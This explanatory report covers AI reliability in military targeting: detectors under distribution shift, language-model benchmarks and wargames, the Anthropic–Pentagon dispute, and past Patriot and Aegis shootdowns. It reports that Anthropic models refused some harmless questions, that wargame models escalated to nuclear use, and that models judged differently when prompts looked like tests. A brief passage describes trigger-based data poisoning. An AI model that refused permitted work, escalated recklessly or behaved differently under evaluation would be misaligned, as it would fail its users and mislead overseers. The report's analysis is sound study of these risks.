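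Such software can be useful even when it is less accurate than an analyst. Analysts in Somalia stopped using an early version of Maven because its markings flickered on and off as it analyzed each video frame separately. Later, as Manson says in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Software can also search far more ground than people can. Maven's developers found it hard to say whether it was better or worse than people overall, partly because they had no baseline for human accuracy.

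Studies from 2026 show that the underlying problem remains. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and snowy Norway. The footage had never been public, so no detector could have trained on it. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, without naming the type. The best scored 29.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed objects, false alarms and how accurately the software draws a box around each object. On a stricter version of this measure, every detector scored below 10 for small objects filmed from the air.

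The measure exaggerates the failure somewhat, because a detector scores lower if its box leaves out a tank's gun barrel. The models were also civilian, so the results do not show how a classified system trained on military data would perform. But even with progress in civilian image recognition, detectors need training on military images, which Liezenga and colleagues conclude is "still crucial".

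By March 2026, automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones that the US was developing for a war in the Pacific, according to Manson in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. The algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but they arrived late and were difficult to install on different companies' drones. These problems are separate from unfamiliar conditions, but they also keep a drone from recognising targets by itself.

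### The same detector over a town

A detector's alarms can become much less trustworthy even if every target looks exactly as it did in training. Suppose that a detector finds 95% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of other objects. Over an armoured column, one object in ten may be a target, but over a town it may be only one in a thousand. For every 100,000 objects, the results would be:

| | One object in 10 is a target | One object in 1,000 is a target |
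|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 10,000 | 100 |
| Targets found | 9,500 | 95 |
| Other objects wrongly flagged | 900 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 91% | 9% |

The model is unchanged, but the town contains so many other objects that the 1% it mistakes for targets outnumber the real targets by ten to one. If *p* is the share of objects that are targets, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.95*p* ÷ (0.95*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)).

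To make 91% of the alarms over the town correct, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%, or one object in 11,000. They could require a higher score before the software raises an alarm, but it would then miss more targets. If a distribution shift, such as unfamiliar roofs and vehicles, raised the false-alarm rate in the town from 1% to 5%, only about 2% of the alarms would be correct.

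This arithmetic also applies to plans for war at sea. Manson told Bateman that US planners might accept less precise algorithms there, reasoning that civilian ships would have had time to leave and almost everything in a given area would be hostile. If so, *p* would be high and most alarms would be right. But *p* would fall if a fishing fleet stayed behind, and users couldn't detect the change from the detector's scores, so they would need another source of information about what is in the area.

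### An enemy who changes the data

An opponent can use camouflage to make a detector miss real targets and decoys to make it flag false ones. The National Academies also describe subtler methods, such as small changes to an image that made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. An opponent with access to the training data can plant examples that make the model fail when a chosen trigger appears but work normally otherwise. Testers may miss this flaw because they cannot try every possible trigger.

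Camouflage alone can make a recognition system much less accurate. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photos of 15 kinds of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on similar photos and 56.8 on camouflaged vehicles. Most of these vehicles were close to the camera and plainly visible, so the main difficulty was telling one type from another. From a drone at long range, the vehicles would also be harder to find. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds drones in Ukraine, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged".

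Decoys can defeat a detector that rarely makes mistakes under ordinary conditions. If an army puts out 90 convincing decoys alongside its 10 real launchers, and the software flags both equally often, only one alarm in ten will be right. A false-alarm rate of 1% measured on ordinary trucks and buildings does not apply to objects built to look like launchers.

An enemy can learn to evade a recognition system without knowing how it works. If vehicles under a certain kind of netting survive and others do not, crews will copy the netting. Each successful use of the system thus gives the enemy a reason to change what it will encounter next, and the training data become increasingly out of date. New conditions are therefore a normal part of war. A driverless-car company, by contrast, can film more pedestrians when its software misses them, and pedestrians are not trying to avoid detection.

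### More varied training data

The most direct remedy is to include the missing conditions in training. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) reports that the choice of training data affected drone detection in thermal images more than the model's version or size did. But armies often lack suitable data because they can't photograph enemy missiles in every season, so developers also use synthetic images.

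Stein and colleagues used an AI image editor to add branches and netting to their training photos. The score on camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering 44% of the drop camouflage had caused, with no meaningful loss on uncamouflaged vehicles. Adding crude black bars to the photos instead raised the score to 62.6, so part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles. But the researchers knew which kinds of camouflage to add. The editor was poor at imitating multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military type, and its images did not improve recognition of vehicles covered in it. Tuning the editor on 14 real examples and using more synthetic images did improve recognition of those vehicles, but lowered the overall camouflaged score from 69.9 to 64.9.

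*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) warns that synthetic images introduce their own distribution shift because they differ from real photographs. It also reports that even large models with broad training perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of data.

More varied training data can also reduce accuracy if the total amount of data stays the same. In Shaya's experiments, a network trained on radar images taken at 30 degrees was 71.0% accurate on images taken at 45 degrees. When the same number of training images covered 15, 30 and 60 degrees, accuracy was 66.6%, because fewer images came from the most useful angle. Shaya did not test whether a much larger set would reverse this. More varied data helps most when developers can predict the conditions a system will face and collect enough data from them, and least in conditions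 nobody foresaw.

### Several sensors

A second sensor can rule out objects that the first misidentifies. Suppose a camera and a radar each detect 95% of targets and wrongly flag 1% of other objects, and the drone attacks only when both agree. If their errors are independent, together they detect about 90% of targets (0.95 × 0.95) and wrongly flag 0.01% of other objects (0.01 × 0.01). Over the town, where one object in a thousand is a target, this would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 9% to 90%.

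In practice, errors from different sensors are seldom independent. If half of the objects that fool the camera also fool the radar, the joint false-alarm rate is 0.5%, and the share of correct alarms drops to about 15%. An enemy can cause such shared errors deliberately with a decoy that has both the shape and the radar reflection of a launcher. Adding sensors therefore protects better against accidental confusion than against deliberate deception.

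Each kind of sensor also fails in its own conditions. Thermal cameras work in darkness, but the best detector Lenhard and colleagues tested missed over 40% of drones. It did worst with very small drones, cluttered city backgrounds and drones as warm as their surroundings. Evaluations of drone detectors rarely cover bad weather or changing seasons, according to *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), so published scores may be too favourable.

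A command centre can combine many more sources than a drone can. US Central Command's version of Maven used 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. A jammed drone can use only the sources it carries. Manson told The Wire China that some American sea drones have a single camera, and that a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. More lenses would help but would make a cheap drone heavier and more expensive.

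### Retraining from combat data

Retraining is the remedy with the strongest evidence from actual war. After Maven's detection scores fell to 10–30% in Ukraine, the US military gathered more satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and asked companies to retrain the algorithms. The scores began to recover, but Manson has not published how far they rose.

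She says the military pressed companies to retrain algorithms overnight, but that the overall recovery still took time. Retraining requires people to collect new images and label them correctly. In Maven's early days, volunteers from the armed services labelled images inconsistently, and some scrawled expletives on them. The US agency that oversees part of the project now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Even fast retraining leaves an army without updated software in the first days of a war, when it may be attacking the most targets.

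Combat data can also be unbalanced, because units will quickly gather many images of common enemy tanks in snow and few of rarer vehicles. Shaya tested a comparable case in which 30 types of vehicle had training images at a new radar angle and 10 had images only at an angle 30 degrees away. Adding the new images lowered accuracy on those 10 types from 41.0% to 28.7%, and the network misidentified 69% of their images as one of the other 30 types. A model retrained on snow images that include tanks but no ambulances could become better at finding tanks in snow and more likely to mistake an ambulance for a tank.

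As a simple precaution, Shaya suggests having software compare the radar's angle, which is always known, with the training angles for each type of vehicle and refer the image to an analyst when the gap is too large. This works because angles are easy to measure, but no instrument measures how much a new kind of netting differs from the old one.

Retraining can also undo earlier progress. When Liezenga and colleagues gave their detectors extra training on civilian drone footage, the detectors got better at finding objects from the air and worse at finding them from the ground. An army therefore has to check every new version against old conditions as well as new ones. Wood and Rebera note that a model may be replaced before anyone has finished reviewing it.

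The data may also be untrustworthy, because the enemy partly controls what a drone films. The National Academies warn that manipulated data can enter during retraining as well as initial training. An opponent who knows that an army retrains every week could place decoys where its drones will film them. If analysts labelled the decoys as real launchers, the next version of the software would be more likely to mistake decoys for launchers.

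## Do general-purpose AI models handle novelty well enough for combat decisions?

A detector that knows only launchers, tanks and trucks has to label a bus as one of the three. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, don't have that limit. Their developers train them on huge collections of text and pictures, which include buses, camouflage nets and accounts of earlier wars. The models also generate sentences, so they can output "a bus, with people getting off" even if no engineer made a category for buses.

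A general-purpose model might be able to reason about a scene that nobody listed in advance. Given a 20-minute-old report of a launcher and a new picture of the same spot, it might notice that the vehicle there has rows of windows, infer that the launcher could have driven away, and conclude that the attack should wait. Operators could also warn it about a new decoy in a sentence or two, whereas a detector would need new labelled images. But the model's answers still come from patterns in its training data, and it can give a plausible account of a vehicle it has misidentified.

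### Planning, target analysis and control of other software

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. In August 2026 the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a general portal that already offered Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

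A planner might have a model summarise reports and draft several ways to carry out an operation. A model used for target analysis is more closely involved in the attack itself. US forces used language models to identify and prioritise targets in the war with Iran, according to *Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 essay by Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a scholar of international law at Utrecht University. In both uses, the model is part of a decision-support system.

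With access to other programs, a model can also act as an agent. It could tell a detector to search an area, request a satellite image, compare the two and add a vehicle to the target list. Errors can accumulate across these steps. If a task has ten steps and each is right 97% of the time, all ten will be right only about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰), assuming that errors are independent and no step corrects an earlier one.

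The strongest models run in data centres, so a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use them. For now they matter mostly before launch, when staff choose targets and write instructions. They are also harder to correct after a surprise than a small detector is. Users can change a model's instructions overnight, but they cannot change what it has learned. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it.

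### Easy questions, asked again and again

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They arranged the questions in 136 groups of four that need the same skill but differ in small ways, such as the names or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times, without search or other software.

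The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get a whole group right if it had to answer each of the four questions correctly four times in a row, which makes 16 correct answers. The average for the same five models fell to 86%. Weaker models fell much further:

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right | All 16 right, visual tasks only |
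|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

The last row matters for drones because a drone could carry only a small model, and the small models in the test did worst. Even Flash-Lite runs in Google's data centres, on far more powerful hardware than the cheap computer boards that Ukrainian companies fit to attack drones.

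If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The best models do better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. An army with enough time could reduce errors on the questions a model sometimes gets right by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but this wouldn't help with questions the model always gets wrong.

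Checking one model's answers against a second company's model catches only some of the errors, because different models often fail on the same question. In one group of four versions of a question about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions together produced 11. The problem resembles the decoy that fools both a camera and a radar, although this question wasn't designed to mislead, and people who reviewed it found nothing ambiguous in it.

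Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. The models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. They also repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects. A target analyst needs the same visual skills to tell whether a vehicle is in front of a wall or behind it, and how many people are nearby. Letting a model reason for longer helped little on visual tasks. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort added only 3 points to its consistency score on these tasks, compared with 42 on mathematical and symbolic ones.

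Kelly and colleagues also found that in 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise. The bus at the roadside is an altered puzzle, because the report mentions a launcher, the location is right and only the vehicle has changed. Broad knowledge gives a model more familiar cases to confuse with a new one, so it may sometimes make this mistake more likely.

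Users also cannot count on a warning when a model is wrong. When the models failed, they nearly always guessed, declining to give a definite answer in only 4% of cases. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. However, OpenAI made the two most accurate models in the test. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models expressed doubt when they were right. If Anthropic's models hedge just as often in correct answers, a commander cannot use the hedging to identify wrong ones.

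### From coffee mugs to combat

These percentages are not error rates for combat. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the models would do better on a random set of easy questions. A military user would also give the model a specialised detector and other tools, which the test did not allow. But combat could be harder than the test in other ways. Most of the test pictures were not made by an enemy to deceive the viewer, and smoke may obscure a drone camera's view.

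The results don't show that people are more reliable overall, either. On the version of each question that the researchers gave to people, individuals were right 91% of the time, less often than the best models. Even that figure overstates human accuracy, because the researchers had already dropped every question that fewer than three of four people could solve. But across the wider set of candidate questions, people did best on visual tasks and worst on mathematics and logic, the reverse of the models' order. This is a reason to have a person check the images even when the model is better at reasoning.

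For unforeseen situations, the gap between the first two columns of the table matters more than either column. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when it had to be right every time. An army that compared the two on single tries would conclude that they were nearly equal, and would then be surprised by how much more often Claude Opus 5.5 failed after a small change in the scene.

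### Wargames

Researchers have studied AI models' judgment, as distinct from their perception, mostly through wargames in which a model reads about a crisis and chooses what to do. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two early experiments. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put several language models into simplified conflicts and found that they tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and did not account for differences between opponents. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, so the results are not a guide to current products.

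Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play two-player games as the leaders of opposing nuclear-armed powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The models received descriptions of the 30 available actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, but no numbers ranking their severity. Both sides moved at once. The software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident or a garbled order, and only the side whose action was replaced was told.

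Nine of the games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline. Payne reports the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of wins against the other two models:

| Model | Open-ended games won | Games with a deadline won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Payne describes one model, evidently GPT-5.2, as apparently passive in open-ended games but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose at a deadline. Someone who had seen only the open-ended games would not have expected this. But the counts are small, and the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so the time limit may not explain the whole reversal.

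No model ever gave in or withdrew, although both options were available. Under pressure, the models at most reduced the violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did occur, and Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not restrain the models.

Newer experiments isolate single causes. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two fictional countries compete for a resource called oranium, and only one of them has nuclear weapons. Nine models each received the same game history and made one decision, in round ten, on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). The researchers changed only the language of the prompt, so any difference between the decisions had to come from that change. The paper's subtitle, *Try Asking It in Japanese*, implies that the language did affect the decisions.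 *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to nuclear proliferation and arms control.

All of these experiments face the objection that a choice in a game may not predict a choice in a war. The oranium study provides some evidence for this objection. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the question was framed as a move in an academic game. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports the effect its title describes. If a model's behaviour depends on whether the prompt looks like a test, test results may overstate or understate what it would do in a headquarters. Real users also give models a different role. Payne's models played heads of state with nobody to overrule them, whereas a targeting cell would ask a model for a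 list of options.

The objection is strongest against claims about how aggressive the models are, such as a prediction that they would start nuclear wars, and weaker against evidence that they are inconsistent. A translation does not change the military situation, so a recommendation that changes with the language is a defect whether or not the model has recognised a game. The refusals are also evidence of inconsistency, because a rewording turned a refusal into a recommendation. The objection also weakens Lamparth and colleagues' comparison less than it weakens a game without human players, since the experts knew that they were only playing too.

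Wargames don't show whether models also judge small tactical decisions badly. The published experiments mostly test how models lead a superpower through a nuclear crisis, which has little in common with deciding whether to call off an attack on a single vehicle.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the general-purpose model Claude, has publicly said that such models are not ready for weapons that leave people out of the loop. In autumn 2025, it discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil with the Pentagon. The Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In his January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon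 contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

On 26 February, Amodei wrote that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". In an earlier email, he had based Anthropic's position on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

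This was an expert judgment rather than a measurement. Anthropic published no error rate for Claude in an autonomous weapon and told the court it had never tested Claude for that use. Kelly and colleagues' results are consistent with that judgment, particularly on visual tasks, but they cannot show how reliable a model must be for use in such a weapon.

The Pentagon's reply to Anthropic was mainly about who decides how its models are used. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Three days later he posted that the Pentagon must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose", and accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the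 negotiations, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose.

None of this addresses Amodei's technical claim, but the Pentagon also had a practical argument. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time to ask for an exception. A ship's crew with seven seconds to decide has no time to make that call. Anthropic answered that it could not interfere because it cannot see the military's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down, so its restrictions existed only in the contract. The government offered no evidence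 to the contrary.

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Before the break he had threatened both to make this designation and to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

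Two courts have since disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government conceded in that case that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Michael said about a week later that the designation still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington hearing a separate challenge under a different law upheld the designation two to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations.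 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The two sides thus meant different things by "unreliable". Amodei worried that the model would make mistakes, which fits NSPM-11's definition of reliability. The majority worried that the model or its maker would decline to do the job. There is some evidence for the second worry. Kelly and colleagues found that only Anthropic's models refused to answer some of the harmless questions in their study, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 1.6% of tries. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude also refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. However, the military uses a separate version whose monitoring cannot block an answer. A refusal and a wrong answer are both failures for an operator in the middle of an attack, but the operator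 can at least see that the model has refused.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing to move all of its classified AI work to other suppliers by October and had begun deploying "military-tuned" models. If those suppliers accept any lawful use, as Hegseth's order requires, their contracts will no longer keep the models out of autonomous weapons, leaving only the law and the Pentagon's own rules to do so.

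### Testing the model or the whole workflow

Shoker and Dorsey think this dispute drew attention to the wrong systems. A company can refuse to supply fully autonomous weapons and still help build software that proposes targets far faster than people can examine them. They call the companies' red lines a remarkably low bar, because decision-support systems are already in use and can cause similar harm even when a person is formally in the loop.

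Shoker and Dorsey mainly object to how the models are tested. The companies set most of their own safety standards, and their tests before release concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The tests that determine whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover international law or military decision support. They also take place in calm, fixed conditions, which reveal little about how a tired officer with a queue of proposed targets would use the model. Shoker and Dorsey therefore want testers to examine the whole workflow, meaning the model together with its data, display, operators, chain of command and pace of work.

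A model's own score can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. One model proposes a wrong target 4% of the time, and staff who distrust it catch 80% of its mistakes. A better model is wrong only 2% of the time, but staff have come to rely on it and catch just 20%. Staff therefore miss wrong targets in 0.8% of cases with the first model (4% × 0.2) and 1.6% with the second (2% × 0.8). The second model would score better when tested alone, but using it would lead to twice as many wrong attacks.

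Other researchers have begun to test models on targeting law and military judgment, which the companies' own test suites don't cover. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) gave 21 commercial models 519 prompts based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics rules, and found "critical gaps". *WARBENCH* (2026) also evaluates models on military decisions. However, both still put questions to a model by itself.

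The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers also evaluate each new Claude model before deployment, using prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing the answers with people's. Shoker and Dorsey object that the results are not open to scrutiny, and that the figures the Pentagon does release tend to measure speed. In one Army exercise, for example, an AI assistant reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians near a target by 97%, but that figure doesn't measure how often the validated information was correct.

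Shoker and Dorsey argue that the public evidence that language models reduce civilian deaths is poor, and that governments should have to prove a system fit for use before deploying it. They do not show that the models have made targeting worse. Testing a whole workflow would be slow, because it needs trained staff, realistic time pressure and planted mistakes. Testers would have to repeat the exercise for every new model, since staff could trust it more or less than the last one. But Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release.

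## What happened when automated defences met situations nobody had planned for?

Warships and missile batteries have paired automated targeting with human crews for decades, so they provide evidence of how a whole workflow copes with surprises. Official inquiries have reconstructed some of the worst mistakes almost minute by minute. The computers in the older cases followed written rules rather than learned models, but their crews, like officers using AI today, had to decide very quickly whether to trust what was on the screen.

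### The Tornado that fitted the description of a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to an air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent when a US Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

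The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar transmitters, so this one appeared to threaten the battery. The crew's equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

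The computer had classified the jet by comparing its flight path and other characteristics, including the missing IFF reply, with stored criteria. Those criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and a Tornado descending toward its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria might have missed an unexpected weapon, but they would have matched fewer friendly aircraft.

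An aircraft that doesn't reply to an IFF query may be an enemy or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because it lost power, and that the cockpit might not have displayed the fault. Ground crew had tested the encrypted signal before the engines started and found it working. Pilots had a procedure for returning without IFF, but this crew had no reason to use it. The battery had never loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, although a power failure might have stopped that signal too.

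People elsewhere had a better view of the airspace, but the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery because their own battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without its normal links, not that the computer made the decision to fire. It judged that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly jet with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture.

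Waiting would probably also have helped, because the computer would have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the crew could have died if they had waited and the missile had been real. The Army had also trained its crews to fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

### An order to get ready that fired a missile

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders wanted a second look before any launch after the Tornado's loss. Units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody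 made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the end of its flight, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lt. Nathan White, was killed.

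The standby setting was supposed to add a human check, but when it was combined with automatic mode, an order to prepare caused the system to fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

US Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this version, a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and alerted a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then reported a missile too. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two launches. The published summary did not explain how operators confused a jet with a much faster missile. Hawley proposed a mechanism more than a decade later. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, warned that investigators of such incidents often lacked the data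 to establish exactly what had failed.

On either account, the crews needed evidence from outside the system, because two batteries with similar radars and software may well make the same mistake.

### Two wrong targets out of eleven

Patriot was there to stop ballistic missiles, and it did that well. It engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

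Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 flights. Although that rate is low, two of the system's eleven targets (18%) were friendly because, as with the detector over the town, real targets were so rare. The board estimated that the some 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

The board considered Patriot's largely automatic operation poorly suited to these conditions, though a heavy missile attack would have required it. Hawley traces the mismatch to the 1970s, when engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many aircraft, where tracks are much easier to confuse. Hawley and his colleagues had found its rules too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning that they handled unusual or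 ambiguous situations unreliably.

The military made several changes after the shootdowns:

- The US Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took them out of the fight, because a ballistic missile can arrive before permission does. No more Iraqi missiles came.
- The Army added checks before an engagement and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, using scenarios like those of 2003.
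- Britain began modifying the Tornado so that the cockpit would warn of every kind of IFF failure, and introduced a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agrees that operators need to intervene, but doubts that people can reliably supervise a system that rarely needs them. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". By 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and operators still changed jobs before they became truly proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

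Hawley does not oppose automatic fire. He argues that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm a crew that insisted on checking everything.

### The airliner that was climbing

The cruiser USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that uses radar and computers to track many targets at once. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both airliners and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

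The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Adm. William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that retraces the decision to shoot down the airliner. Aegis picked up an IFF signal of a type airliners use. An operator then detected a second signal, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced the aircraft as an F-14. The airliner was not sending that signal. The operator's equipment was set to listen for replies from around the airfield, and somebody had to move that setting by hand as the airliner flew away, so the equipment may have picked up another aircraft still near Bandar Abbas. One officer suggested the contact could be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label.

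Capt. Will Rogers had less than five minutes to respond after learning of the possible threat. The aircraft was approaching at five to six miles a minute, and he needed to act before it came much closer than ten miles. It did not answer repeated radio warnings. It was also 27 minutes later than any scheduled departure and a few miles off the centre of its air corridor.

The altitude reports were correct until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. An officer then told Rogers that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, and three others in the room thought so too. The airliner was actually climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Rogers gave the order 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Investigators found that Aegis had recorded the data accurately, but they could not explain the crew's mistake.

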